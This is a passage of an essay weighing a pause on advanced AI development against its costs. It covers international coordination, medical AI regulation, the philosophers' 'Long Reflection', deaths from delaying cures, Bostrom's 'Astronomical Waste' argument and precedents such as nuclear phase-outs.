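Many people who want a slowdown have therefore asked for countries to slow down together. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request implies that those tools don't exist yet. A country that slows down alone also can't rely on others to discover the dangers for it, as the United States did with thalidomide, because the harm from a disaster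 abroad could spread across borders.

### Medical AI already in use

Deferring the most advanced systems need not hold back the AI that hospitals use. The FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a proposal by Senator Bill Cassidy that would let the agency assess changes to such software on a rolling basis, so patients would get improved versions sooner. A government could adopt this proposal and still pause the training of larger general-purpose models.

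Specialised medical tools and general-purpose models aren't completely separate, because drug researchers and doctors use both. If general-purpose models were paused, patients would lose whatever the next one would have added to the specialised tools. That could be a lot if forecasts of AI-driven research are right, and very little if progress depends mainly on slow clinical trials.

### The long reflection

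Some philosophers have proposed a much longer wait, for reasons that have little to do with medicine. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord suggested that once humanity is reasonably safe from destroying itself, it should begin a "Long Reflection", a long period spent working out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. William MacAskill wrote in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that many centuries of this would be worthwhile before people settled other stars or permanently fixed one set of values. He doubted that it would happen and treated it as an ideal to approach.

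Neither of them proposed stopping medical research. Ord expected people to go on pursuing knowledge, prosperity and justice during the reflection, and many of them to take little interest in it. The proposal also doesn't settle whether to build advanced AI now, because the reflection starts only after humanity has reached safety, and some people think humanity will need AI to get there.

A cure for ageing is hard to classify. It might count as ordinary medicine, or as a permanent change to human life that ought to wait, for example because rulers might never die. Delaying a cure for all causes of death by a century would mean about 6.2 billion deaths at today's rate, including many people born after the delay began.

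That sum shows the scale of what would be at stake, but the drug and energy record doesn't support using it as an estimate. The losses in that record often shrink when a substitute arrives, as happened when R21 followed the first malaria vaccine. Over a century, ordinary research would probably find many of the same cures, so multiplying one year's toll by a hundred exaggerates the loss.

The case for waiting centuries also depends on whether possible future people matter as much as people now alive, which death counts cannot settle. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that if all possible future people count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If only people now alive count, that gain would not justify a delay of even one century, because nearly all of them would be dead by the end of it.

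The record provides more evidence about whether a long deferral would last. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law after 22 years. Austria has kept its ban on nuclear power since 1978, but the neighbouring Czech Republic runs reactors. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing everyone from taking irreversible steps would require something close to a world government, which might do lasting damage of its own.
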